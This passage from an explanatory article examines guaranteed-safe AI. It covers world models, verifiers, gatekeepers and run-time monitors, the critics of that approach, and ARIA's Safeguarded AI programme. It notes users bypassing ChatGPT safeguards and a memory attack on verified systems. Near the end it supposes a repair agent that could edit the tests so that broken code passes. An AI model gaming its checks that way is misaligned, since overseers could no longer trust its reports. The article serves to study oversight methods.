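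Learned policies can also work on real hardware without any guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulator fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The essay acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. A mistake in table tennis also does little harm.

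### Errors outside the dynamics

In a chain of subtasks, the next policy takes over when a signal indicates that the robot has reached the current subgoal. Suppose each of five subtasks has a proved success probability of 0.99, so the guaranteed success probability for the whole task is $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. If each arrival signal is false with probability 0.02, the next policy may start outside its entry set, where nothing has been proved, or the robot may stop short of the final goal. The guarantee then drops to $0.99^5 \times 0.98^5 \approx 0.86$.

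If the sensor is never off by more than five centimetres, the designer can require the reading to be at least five centimetres inside the region before counting an arrival. The target becomes smaller and harder to reach, but the certificate applies again. This doesn't help with rare large errors, such as when a laser scanner misses a glass door.

A certificate assigns a single number to all situations that look the same in the model, even if they differ in some hidden state. Suppose an empty van can brake at 5 m/s² and a loaded one at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s the empty van needs 40 metres to stop and the loaded one needs 50. With 45 metres left to stop, the van is in the invariant set only if it is empty, but a shield based on the empty van's braking rate will let it continue either way. The designer has to measure the load or assume that the van is always loaded.

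**Other agents.** People can change their behaviour in response to the robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing intervention. The safety estimate from those miles may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof that assumes a fixed model of traffic has the same weakness, because deploying the car changes the traffic. A model that lets other drivers do anything their vehicles are physically capable of would still hold, but it would make the car more cautious than most passengers would accept.

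A more careful proof won't reveal a hazard that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One known attack of this kind reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program wrote there.

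### The dispute over general-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to extend this kind of proof beyond robots. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The system could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to check what the system does.

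Testers can miss a serious failure, and an adversary may be better at finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although its developers had evaluated it for months. They argue that AI systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet comparable standards, and that developers should have to show that their systems do.

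The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned black-box simulator |
| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning and tested against human-made ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
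| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The neural dynamics of Wu and colleagues would be at about level 1. A single system can mix levels, for example with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of people and the open world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs will concern only simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and would also need detailed data on its current state. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had guarantees about the design of its software, but these did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. He expects guarantees to last for short periods at best.

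Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. When a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model only has to be *sound*. For example, it can state that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. If this is true, a proof that uses it is valid, and the verifier doesn't need exact data on the machine's starting state. To model people, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every one of them. The paper accepts that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour is probably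 out of reach, since such a model would itself be a general AI.

This reply works when physics limits what people can do. A pedestrian can step in any direction but can't run at 20 m/s, so a car can keep enough distance. The reply works much less well for an AI system that gives advice. If the model allows a reader to respond in any way, some responses to almost any useful advice cause harm, so the verifier can approve almost no useful advice. Ruling out the harmful responses requires a claim about how people behave, which the critics think nobody can justify.

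Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But those predictions might exist only inside the AI's own network, in a form that no person can audit and no verifier can use. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to build one, but the assumptions can still be false, and a guarantee of 99.9% can give a false impression of precision if nobody knows how wrong the model is.

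Proponents have a second safeguard in case the model is wrong, a *run-time monitor* that compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a more cautious backup when they differ. For the walker, the monitor can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 3 after each upward step and by 7/9 after each downward step, and raise an alarm at 100. If $p$ is 0.1, the score doesn't change on average, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, for the same reason that a certificate limits the probability of failure. If $p$ is 0.3, the alarm comes after about 30 steps on average. A trip home takes about two steps, so by then the walker has made about 15 trips and had about an even chance of failing at least once.

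A monitor is therefore useful when errors do a little harm at a time, but much less so when the first failure is a disaster. The backup must also be able to recover when it takes over. The essay describes a design that checks this in advance, much as Yun and colleagues do with their recoverable set. Checking a few steps ahead is easier than proving safety for the whole task, but it still depends on a model of what the backup can do.

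### Where this research stood in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and initially directed at the UK research agency ARIA. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

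In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the Safeguarded AI programme cancelled its funding for specialised machine-learning research because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original demonstrations were based on the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which events had disproved.

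Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software. Reach-avoid supermartingales remain on its list of useful certificates, and it still hopes to return to power grids, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end. One has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

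Dalrymple has since turned to a different approach to alignment, based on moral realism, which he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

ARIA attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress. It doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved impossible, so the critics can't cite the change as confirmation. But ARIA won't run a second round of physical applications, which would have been the most direct answer to them. Their objection is also weakest for software.

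### Regions, safe sets and models for text and code

Shabadi and Alur define their graphs broadly enough to include agents built on language models. Each edge is an agent that turns an input into an output and leaves a *trace* of how it did so. The trace can be a robot's trajectory or the text a language model generates along the way, including any calls to tools such as a search engine. In one of their examples, one agent collects figures on a country's literacy rate over five decades from either UNESCO or the World Bank, and another writes a program to plot them. The loss measures how much information the agents invent, which another language model could score.

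The algorithm needs only samples from the agents, so it doesn't require a model of how a language model works. The resulting bound applies to the kinds of inputs in the sample. The language model that assigns the scores is also a sensor, so the loss is wrong if that model misses an invented figure. The experiments used only control tasks, not language models.

For an agent that repairs software, a subgoal region could be the set of project states in which all tests pass. This has the same weakness as a false arrival signal, because tests can pass on a broken program, and an agent with access to the tests could change them. The safe set could contain the states in which every file outside the project is unchanged and no password has left the machine. A shield could check each command before it runs. To stay in an invariant set, the agent would also have to avoid actions that can't be undone,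 such as sending an email. Deleting a file can be undone if a snapshot of the disk includes it.

The environment model is most convincing when the agent's output is a program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes translating C code into Rust with a proof that both versions behave identically and that the new one is free of certain security flaws. The environment model then consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can and cannot do. The assumptions about the attacker could still be wrong, as the attacks on memory chips show, but there are far fewer of them than in a model of society.

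The paper's example at the other end is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person who receives it and what they do next, so a formal specification would need a very detailed model of the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. For some work, the designer can avoid both problems by limiting what the agent can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover. The prover's rules are the environment model, and the AI's only possible effect is to add a proved statement to a library.
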